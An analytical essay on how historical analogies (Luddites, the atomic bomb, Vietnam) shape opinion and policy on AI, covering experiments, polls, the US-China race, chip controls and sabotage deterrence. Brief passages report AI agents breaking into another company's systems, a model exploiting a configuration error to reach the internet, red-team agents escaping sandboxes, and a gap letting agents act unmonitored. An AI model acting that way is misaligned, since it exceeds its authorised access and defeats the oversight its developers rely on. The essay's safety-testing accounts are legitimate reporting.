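The story of the Luddites or the bomb can change what people think about AI, whether or not the comparison is good. Psychologists and political scientists have measured such effects by giving similar groups of people slightly different texts and comparing their answers. Scholars of foreign policy have looked for the same effects in records of real decisions. Most of the evidence on AI comes from surveys.

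### Irrelevant resemblances

In American debates about going to war since the 1970s, supporters have usually cited the failure to stop Hitler, and opponents have cited Vietnam. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, tested whether trivial reminders of these wars would sway people. He gave 42 political science undergraduates an invented international crisis and asked what the United States should do. The important facts were the same for everyone, but minor details recalled the Second World War in one version and Vietnam in another. For example, refugees fled in boxcars in one and in small boats in the other. Students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention, although the way refugees travel is no guide to whether intervention would work.

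Experts made the same kind of mistake. Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional. The Los Angeles Times' *Analogies* (1989) reports that sportswriters preferred a player from the same town as a famous one. These groups were small, so the experiments show that irrelevant details can matter but give only a rough idea of how much. People judging an invented crisis also have little other information to use.

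The same article describes experiments on how people find analogies. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when any ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue around it. Some people had first read about a general whose full army would have set off the mines on any road to an enemy fortress, so he sent small groups down many roads at once to meet there. The doctor can likewise aim weak rays at the tumour from several directions. Most people solved the puzzle when given a hint to use the story, but only one in five used it without a hint.

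In a later experiment, most people who read about weak lasers mending the filament of a light bulb then solved the tumour puzzle unaided. The solution was the same as the general's, but lasers look more like medical rays than soldiers do. A past case may therefore come to mind because it looks like the present one, even if the causes differ. People seem to do better when they invent their own analogies, which usually share an underlying structure with the problem. But most people who hear that AI is like the power loom or the bomb did not think of the comparison themselves.

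### Who plays whom

Supporters of the Gulf War of 1991 compared the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, to Hitler. For *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (1992), Spellman and Holyoak surveyed 122 students in Los Angeles in the two days after the war began. They told the students to suppose someone had said "Hussein is analogous to Hitler". The students, who did not have to agree with the comparison, then named the best match in the Second World War for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George Bush.

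Many students could not complete the matching task. Forty-one gave no match for Bush, the United States or both, and 15 did not match Iraq with Germany. Spellman and Holyoak based their main analysis on 42 students who showed basic knowledge of the war and gave one of the expected answers. Of these, 21 matched Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with itself, and 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only 8 matched Bush with the leader of one country and the United States with a different country.

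The match students chose for one country also affected their other matches. Among students who matched the United States with itself, 8 of the 16 who found a match for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. None of the 7 who had already matched the United States with Britain chose Britain again for Saudi Arabia.

In a second experiment, 76 students read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but emphasising different people and events. One stressed Churchill's leadership and Britain's part in the fighting, and another Roosevelt and American supplies. Of the 25 students who read one of these two and kept leader and country together, 22 gave the pairing their history favoured. The other two histories were meant to make students pair Churchill with the United States or Roosevelt with Britain, and they mostly failed. A writer can therefore change which leaders and countries readers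 match in an analogy without saying anything false, but readers resist combinations that make little sense to them.

Arguments about AI also depend on which historical role each party is given. Goedecke, for example, claims that programmers are the mechanics who built the looms, not the weavers. Someone who compares China with Germany as the Allies saw it in 1941 will want to build quickly, while someone who compares it with the Soviet Union in 1958 will want to check whether it is really racing, and both can support their comparison with accurate history.

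Spellman and Holyoak write that it would hardly be an exaggeration to say that the United States went to war over an analogy. Their experiments did not test this claim, because they told students to assume the analogy and their analysis did not measure whether it made anyone more willing to fight.

### What officials did in private

Leaders use analogies in public. In July 1950, when President Truman asked Congress to send troops to Korea, he cited "the fateful lesson of the 1930's", that appeasement leads to more aggression. But a leader may choose a policy for other reasons and look for a precedent afterwards.

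In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) tried to determine whether officials use analogies to think or only to persuade. He studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South. He argued that officials did both, and that analogies helped them define the problem, judge the stakes and predict the result of each option.

Khong looked at what officials said in private, where they had less need to impress the public, and at whether their analogies could explain the option they chose. President Johnson could have withdrawn from Vietnam or attacked with much greater force, but he increased the bombing and the number of troops gradually. The Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler, was an argument for fighting, but not for fighting cautiously. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was an argument for staying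 out. The Korean War fits the decision better. American troops had saved South Korea, but China had entered the war when they advanced towards its border, so the lesson was to fight without provoking China.

This is better evidence than a speech because it connects an analogy with the details of a decision, but it is not conclusive. China also bordered North Vietnam, so officials could have feared its intervention without thinking about Korea. They could also have used the analogy to persuade one another, since people justify themselves in private meetings too.

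Khong told the Los Angeles Times that the comparison with Korea had misled the policymakers of the 1960s. He advised considering many competing analogies instead of staying with the first one that comes to mind. The same article gives another example, from the political scientist Deborah Larson. At the Potsdam conference in 1945, Truman told an aide that Stalin reminded him of Tom Pendergast, a Missouri party boss who had helped his career. Larson thinks this comparison led Truman to believe that Stalin would keep his word and allow free elections in eastern Europe.

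### Analogies in speeches and forecasts

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president's foreign policy decisions. In some versions, the president justified the decision with a historical analogy. Compared with versions that had no analogy, these raised the belief that the president had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

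An analogy won more approval for the president's choice than an appeal to gut feeling, but no more than other reasoned justifications, such as the advice of experts. People may therefore have approved because the president gave a reason, rather than because the reason came from history. The experiments also measured approval of a leader's choice, not belief in a forecast such as the inevitability claim.

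Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, tested how historical analogies affect forecasts. Participants read an explanation of the Second World War that blamed either the harsh Versailles Treaty of 1919 or appeasement at Munich. They then read an invented newspaper article in which the United States was either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran. Ghilani and colleagues expected people to be more pessimistic when the American policy matched the one they had just seen blamed for the war.

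Participants estimated how likely Iran was to do each of three things, with the estimates adding up to 100 per cent. Ghilani and colleagues turned the answers into a score from −100 to 100, where a higher score meant that peaceful use of nuclear energy seemed more likely relative to military use. In the first study, with 132 mostly Belgian students, people whose lesson matched the American policy averaged about −12, and the others averaged about 0. In a repeat with 392 British adults, the difference nearly disappeared, with averages of about 14 and 15.

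Across Ghilani and colleagues' four experiments, the average effect was very small, at 0.08 of a standard deviation. It was larger, at 0.24, among people whose knowledge of the current dispute was one standard deviation below average. They noticed this pattern while exploring the data from their first study, but registered it as a prediction before running the other three. If it also holds for AI, a story about the Luddites would affect the forecasts of people who know little about AI more than those of people who follow it closely.

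Reading about an event for a few minutes is also very different from living through it. Schuman and Corning (2006), in *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam*, report surveys in five American states in 2004 and 2005 that asked whether the Iraq war was more like Vietnam or the Second World War. People who had been alive during the Vietnam War were more likely to choose Vietnam. Other differences between older and younger people may explain part of this, since people can't be randomly assigned to a generation. Still, the result suggests that people draw analogies from events they remember, which nobody alive can do with the Luddites.

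### An experiment on an AI arms race

The rival claim is itself something people hear in speeches and news reports, so researchers can test how it affects opinion. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, included such an experiment in a survey of 2,000 American adults. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter that describes it, shows that everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some people then read one of three short news articles, while a control group read none:

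| Article | Argument | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of a race | A race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | A race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

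On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Of the three articles, only the one quoting Musk clearly changed opinion, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Respondents could agree more or less strongly, so this figure is not the share of people who changed sides.

Hawking's article also warned of a catastrophic war but had little effect. The difference may have come from the speaker, the appeal to common humanity or chance, and the experiment can't separate these because each argument had a different speaker. Everyone, including the control group, had just read that a race was beginning, so the experiment shows only how people who have heard about a race respond to further arguments. Measuring the effect of talk of a race would require some respondents to read about American and Chinese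 AI without any mention of one.

The Americans surveyed also estimated how likely the two countries were to cooperate on particular problems. On average, they put the chance at 48 per cent for making sure AI systems' aims match human values, and 40 per cent for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. Many of them therefore did not assume that China would refuse every agreement. If the race is a stag hunt, whether the countries cooperate can depend on such trust.

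### Speed or safety in recent polls

In the 2019 survey, 45 per cent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average and 7 per cent called it the best in the world. Of those asked about the United States, 36 per cent rated its research above average and 10 per cent called it the best. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Americans were three times as likely to say that China was more advanced in AI as to say that the United States was, although many were unsure. In the same survey, Pew found in June 2026 that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI.

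RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* likewise reports strong support for American leadership. But it also notes that the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's American stores after its release in January 2025. People give up nothing by telling a pollster that the country should lead, and many who want it to lead may still use a rival's products.

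*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes polls by the firm Change Research that asked people to choose between stricter rules for AI and a lead over China. Their answers show what they would give up for the lead, which asking how important it is does not. In April 2026, a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats or independents did, but more of them supported it than opposed it, even when the question included this warning about China.

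The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive. A majority in that poll also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress. Politicians can therefore cite the polling accurately whether they argue that voters want to beat China or that voters would put safety first. Swartz doesn't give the exact percentages for these choices or the full wording of the questions, so the size of the majority is hard to judge. Small changes in wording could affect the answers, because "possibly losing the lead" is a milder threat than losing a war.

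These polls suggest that mentioning China is not enough to turn most Americans against AI rules. They don't show how majority support for the rules would change over a long campaign. Respondents read one sentence about falling behind China, whereas the alarm over the missile gap lasted for years. Campaigners for safety rules would also have years to make their case, so the majority could grow as well as shrink.

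Leaders can also decide without consulting the public. Blair and colleagues cite research showing that public opinion limits what leaders can do abroad, but the public has less chance to influence leaders who decide secretly or quickly, as Truman did on the hydrogen bomb.

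## How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Hatz's review of 43 works shows which parts of nuclear history scholars have tried to apply to AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language writing that uses the nuclear case to give advice on governing AI, and sorted the works by the problem each addresses.

Some of the works study the years around 1945, when scientists and governments first tried to control a technology they barely understood. In one of them, Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not count on secrecy to win time for safety research, because key ideas would leak even under wartime security and rival teams would stay close behind. Other works apply strategic ideas such as deterrence, or discuss models for international institutions, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check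 nuclear material. The rest cover safety rules within a single country and draw on nuclear power stations rather than bombs. Hatz finds these works quite optimistic, perhaps because a government can regulate its own companies without a rival's agreement.

The works mostly agree on how AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI is software and hard to detect, while a bomb is a physical object. Private companies lead the work on AI, whereas governments took control of nuclear weapons early. AI also advances faster and has uses throughout the economy. No event has given governments a common picture of AI's dangers, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

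Hatz cites several critics who think these differences make the nuclear case useless as a guide. Kaushik objects, as do Klyman and Piliero, that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology. Stewart stresses that AI is hard to detect, and Sepasspour that it develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a mismatch can be instructive. For example, scholars who examined the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI" learned that methods designed for uranium would work badly on software that keeps changing.

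Her reply is sound, but it justifies only a modest use of history. An analogy that mainly shows what won't work can't support a prediction that AI will follow the path of the bomb. Her sample also can't show how many scholars find the comparison useful, because she included only works that examine a nuclear case closely and make recommendations. Scholars who thought the comparison worthless would have had little reason to write such a paper.

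### Whether anyone can stop AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and AI data company founder Alexandr Wang make a strong version of the inevitability claim. They write that governments see AI as a means to military dominance, and that voluntary pauses by industry "cannot change this reality".

AI resembles the atomic bomb in that no single group can suppress the knowledge needed to build it. Physicists in several countries understood the importance of fission within weeks of its discovery, and today several companies in at least two countries know how to build advanced AI. But the bomb earned nothing while scientists were working on it, and it took a government at war to fund it. AI companies sell products while they develop the technology, which gives investors a reason to keep funding them. Maas thought restraint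 was easier when a project had nothing profitable to sell along the way, so in this respect AI should be harder to stop than the bomb.

Stopping AI should be easier in another respect. The US Army built its atomic bomb factories in secret, but a company that wants a new data centre, a building full of computers that run AI, needs land, a lot of electricity and usually a local permit.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped some of its own work twice in 2026, which tests the claim that nobody can pause. In July, during an evaluation, its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) cites this incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety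 rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios, this pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at releasing OpenAI's latest models.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their closed environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that agents moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found and resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after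 security overhaul* (2026).

Together the two pauses lasted less than a month, compared with seven months for the moratorium on recombinant DNA. OpenAI set its own terms, which bound no other developer, and started again after making repairs. A halt would require every leading developer to stop for as long as the danger lasted, and a way to check that they had stopped. Still, OpenAI paused while it had competitors, which counts against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. We can't tell whether it would have stayed paused if the repairs had taken a year.

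Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. An industry-wide slowdown would be a much larger step than a pause by one company, but it would still not be a halt.

### The vote on data centres

Voters also tried to restrain data centres through local ballot measures on 3 November. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) counted nearly 40 measures in ten states, of which the technology industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 per cent of voters chose restrictions. Citizens, rather than officials, initiated more than half of the measures. Technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a group that opposes data centres and so has a reason to stress the imbalance.

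These results show that local opposition can beat a rich industry, but they are weak evidence that people can stop AI. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about electricity bills, land use and local control. Those concerns would disappear if a company built a data centre in a desert and paid for its own power station, but the AI inside it would be no safer. In UA.News' *Sanders calls for US moratorium on data centers*, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett says he expects construction to continue and that the local measures will mostly not affect existing projects, while a senior Meta executive says building will become more difficult.

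Companies can also build data centres elsewhere. *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet American Journal News, describes the Trump administration's plan to allow data centres on federal land, partly to get around local and state opposition. Several Democrats have proposed bills to prevent this.

A national moratorium would close that route within the United States. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one, and on 17 November leading House Democrats, including some newly elected members, also called for one (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026)). But President Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in 2027.

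It is also unclear how far states have gone in restricting data centers. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners, says New York's governor announced a one-year moratorium. American Journal News wrote in November that lawmakers there were still considering what would be the first statewide ban.

The closest precedent for banning data centres is nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Germany and Italy closed their reactors while other countries kept building them, and a country or state could likewise keep out data centres while AI development continued elsewhere. A US moratorium on new data centres would do more than most local bans because so many leading AI companies are American. It would limit new computing capacity, but companies could still train AI in the data centres they already have.

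### Racing China

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies are already paying for several such projects, and that investment in training AI had doubled every year for nearly a decade.

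The case for the nuclear comparison is that AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, and the United States can't be sure what China will do. The Allies were in a similar position in 1941, when they couldn't rule out a German bomb.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower everyone else, a rival that sees itself losing may attack before the leader finishes building it. Racing also leaves less time to make sure people can control the system, and whoever does control it may have enough power to threaten democracy in their own country. They think the United States and China face a problem of trust, like the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

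This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to bring a quick and total victory, but it is weaker against someone who expects a series of smaller military advantages. In that case, no single advantage would be worth a war, but a country that fell behind would still be worse off.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, questions whether the race exists in the form Americans describe. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, and that talk of a race makes cooperation harder. His argument resembles Belfield's about the missile gap and has the same limit, since evidence from one year can't rule out a sprint that begins the next. China is plainly competing in AI, as the Soviet Union was in missiles, so the useful question is what it is trying to build and how fast.

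Scholars in Hatz's review generally avoid calling the whole AI competition an arms race because most AI is not a weapon, though they accept that military AI could start one. One of them, Barnhart, compares the AI competition to the space race, in which both governments wanted prestige. If prestige matters as much as security, better intelligence about China would ease the competition less than Belfield would hope.

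The American and Chinese governments' behaviour in 2026 falls somewhere between a race and a truce. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported its claim that both leaders had agreed on the term. But the Chinese statement, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

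Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

On 19 November, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Days earlier, Washington had moved to further restrict China's access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

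People who say America must race because China would never accept limits should therefore explain why the American president was the one publicly refusing them. Xi's words don't prove that China would keep an agreement. The country that is behind gains most from slowing the leader, and the Soviet Union called for a ban on atomic weapons in 1946 while secretly building a bomb. But nobody will know whether China would accept verified limits until someone offers them.

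### Calling critics Luddites

In December 2025, when Sanders first called for a moratorium on data centres, he said he wanted to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up". Nichols (2026) collects some of the replies in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*. The Washington Post's editorial page wrote that a ban would "make the Luddites look good". A writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, had already dismissed a warning about lost jobs as "Luddite legerdemain". Sanders answered that he was not a Luddite.

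The best argument for using "Luddite" as an insult is that machinery eventually made most people much richer, and a country that had banned it would have stayed poor. The historical record supports that argument, but it doesn't show that the workers who objected misunderstood their own interests, since handloom weavers' wages fell.

Brian Merchant, who wrote *Blood in the Machine* about the Luddites, wants the movement's critics to take the workers' complaint seriously. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) builds on his account and asks who decides what AI is for and who gains or loses from it. It proposes rules for how employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers. The Nottingham letter-writers made similar demands in 1811.

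Merchant's defence fits the stocking knitters better than the croppers, who were trying to keep out machines that would do their whole job. Nichols writes that the croppers resisted power looms, but they actually resisted gig mills and shearing frames. This mistake obscures the difference between the two groups, which matters for AI. An illustrator who wants to be paid when a company trains AI on her drawings is in the knitters' position and may accept a bargain, while a translator whose customers no longer need a translator is closer to a cropper.

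AI may also leave displaced workers with fewer alternatives than the hand spinners, who could take up weaving. Amodei, whom Nichols quotes, describes AI as "a general labor substitute for humans". If he is right, displaced workers may have no other trade to move into, and Ricardo's 1821 worry about machinery that could do all the work would be more relevant than the history of spinning. But this is a forecast by someone whose company sells AI.

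In other ways, workers are better placed than they were in 1812, when unions were illegal and few men could vote. American screenwriters could legally strike over AI in 2023, and voters could restrict data centres without resorting to sabotage.

The midterm results have already led to offers of better terms. A day after the vote, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, urged Democrats in Congress to pass a law making data centres that use at least 100 megawatts pay the full extra cost of their electricity, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. Such a law would be harder to withdraw than the short-lived concessions Nottingham hosiers made to the Luddites.

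The Luddite comparison helps little in assessing the fear that AI could kill people on a large scale. Sanders cited a threat to "humanity's future" as a reason for a moratorium, along with jobs and the environment. Dividing the profits more fairly would answer the complaint about jobs, but it would not make a dangerous system safe. Calling Sanders a Luddite doesn't answer the fear of mass deaths either, because the Luddites made no claim about human survival.

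### The builders who are afraid

Hendrycks and colleagues compare Szilárd and Oppenheimer with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI and now fear it could threaten humanity's existence. In both cases, experts who understood the work early also warned about it early. Their warnings are worth hearing for that reason, but experts can still be wrong. Szilárd was right about the chain reaction, while Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere was wrong.

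The comparison is closer for people who are still building AI. A company that expects danger can argue that a more careless company would otherwise develop the technology first, as Szilárd and Frisch feared Germany would. But the American government could not order German physicists to stop, whereas it could order all American AI companies to stop at once. Competition among those companies gives each of them a reason to continue, but the argument from 1941 applies to the country as a whole only when its rivals are foreign.

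AI company leaders also have more power over their work than the physicists had. OpenAI's managers could stop training within days of an incident, while Szilárd's petition apparently never reached Truman. The leaders still depend on investors, though, who expect a profit and not just an explanation of how the money was spent, which Byrnes thought Congress would want.

People's warnings about AI don't always predict what they will do with power over it. Elon Musk, whose warning about an AI race Zhang and Dafoe used in their experiment, now owns an AI company. Mother Jones reports that he spent $474 million in the 2026 elections on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI. He had other political aims, so we can't assume all the money was meant to speed up AI, but it went to the side that opposed a slowdown.

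The physicists could calculate that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Fujimoto and Benz write that researchers' methods for taking AI systems apart and explaining how they work can't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept. A builder who is told that the danger is small therefore has to rely on judgement.

Outside review has improved since 1942. In 2026, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

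Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. AI researchers are unlikely to get such clear news, because their rivals are building AI. They could decide in advance what evidence would make them stop, such as evidence that no foreign rival was close or that they could not contain their own system. Most of the physicists in 1944 had not done this.

### Controlling chips

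The most developed proposals for controlling AI treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. Training a leading AI system takes large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors could count them, check where they are and look for smuggling. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building a location check into the chips' software. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the works Hatz reviews, proposes that the leading countries regulate their own AI, share its benefits and jointly restrict other countries' access to chips unless they join.

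Hatz reports that Baker, after studying how inspectors verified nuclear treaties, thinks verifying an AI treaty may be manageable if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. His optimism has some basis, because a treaty could treat a large undeclared data centre as a violation in itself, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have treated a secret uranium mine.

Unlike nuclear material, chips are not radioactive, so an inspector can't find a hidden store with a radiation detector. The same chip can train a dangerous system or run a hospital's software. Inspectors under the INF Treaty only had to tell two missiles apart, but an inspector of AI would have to find out what a computer was calculating without learning a company's secrets. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, therefore urges researchers to make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart before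 anyone signs a treaty.

Copying is a harder problem. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's *weights*, and anyone who steals it can run the system without repeating the training. Unlike a stolen bomb, the stolen file can be copied any number of times. Chip controls would still limit how many copies the thief could run at once, but they are most useful before a dangerous model exists.

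In 2026 the United States was restricting chip sales to China to keep its own lead, whereas a treaty based on chips would limit both countries and let each check the other. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, warn that rivals will not see a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's advantage, as Moscow thought the Baruch Plan would. Export controls may still help a later agreement by giving China something to bargain for, but they also encourage China to make its own chips. If it succeeds, chip production will be less concentrated.

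### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can deter one another without waiting for a treaty. They propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, in which a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals might start by secretly disrupting its training and go as far as bombing its data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the AI deterrent already exists because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They say governments could make it more stable by stating in advance how they would respond, letting rivals see into data centres and building the centres far from cities.

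Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, but deterrence by sabotage requires acting before a rival succeeds. Each government must therefore judge how close the other is and which project is dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that setting such thresholds and watching rival projects are among the hardest problems their plan faces. The missile gap shows that a government can be badly wrong even when counting objects as large as missile launchers. OpenAI's monitoring was also incomplete, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the company does.

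Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Leaders may decide that a strike is more dangerous than the weapon, and the threat of a strike will not deter a rival that expects them to decide this.

Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz also discusses, propose nearly the opposite. They suggest that states should threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks important AI facilities, so that rival AI powers can coexist in relative peace. If such threats worked, they would protect the projects that Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave vulnerable. Both groups borrow their ideas from nuclear deterrence, so we can't choose between them from that history alone. The sabotage plan might discourage an obvious attempt at domination, but it would control gradual progress poorly,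 because no single step would justify an attack.

### Promises that nobody can check

Milder measures have made more progress. The channel for AI incidents resembles the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it would also be useful if an AI system escaped from its developer and crossed a border, but it places no limit on what either country builds.

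After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Chinese state media reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control. Even if both leaders meant to make the agreement Bessent described, outsiders could not easily check whether they kept it. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer read a computer's recommendation before approving it. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme under a ban that had no inspections. Still, a promise may give officers a reason to object when someone breaks it.

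In the United States, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September that covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and Common Dreams dismisses it as "promises" of self-regulation. That may be too harsh, because an auditor who publishes bad news can embarrass a company. But a voluntary scheme would matter most when it begins to cost companies money, and they can leave it at that point.

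Binding safety rules might slow AI more than any of these agreements, even if no government intended them to. Strict rules helped make American nuclear reactors far more expensive. Several works in Hatz's review propose requiring AI developers to show that a system is safe enough before they go ahead, as nuclear regulators require for reactors. Such a rule would stop developers who couldn't show this, even without a ban on AI.

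### The differences that matter

Fujimoto and Benz repeat three contrasts that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison draw between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it changes faster than negotiators can work. They conclude that it may be too early for formal arms control and recommend exchanging information first to build trust. They describe AI as advancing in small laboratories and computing clusters, which understates how much the leading companies depend on huge data centres. That dependence is the main reason to think governments could control AI.

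| Difference | The nuclear case | AI | Does it make stopping AI easier or harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | Governments paid for the bomb and owned it | Companies compete for customers and investors | Harder overall, because building pays along the way. Easier in one respect, because a government can regulate every firm in its territory |
| General use | A bomb has one main use, though reactors also produce power | The same system can write software, help doctors and assist an army | Harder, because a broad ban would cost many people something they want |
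| Copying of software | Each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | A thief can copy a trained model at almost no cost | Harder once a dangerous model exists. It makes little difference before then |
| Speed | The first test came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and treaties took decades | Systems can change greatly during a single negotiation | Harder, because rules go out of date and officials have less time to learn |
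| Concentrated chip supply | Many countries have some uranium | A few companies make the most advanced chips | Easier, as long as the supply stays concentrated and new methods don't greatly reduce the number of chips needed |
| No agreed disaster | Hiroshima showed everyone what the weapon could do | Experts still disagree about how bad the danger is | Harder, because governments have no shared reason to accept the costs |
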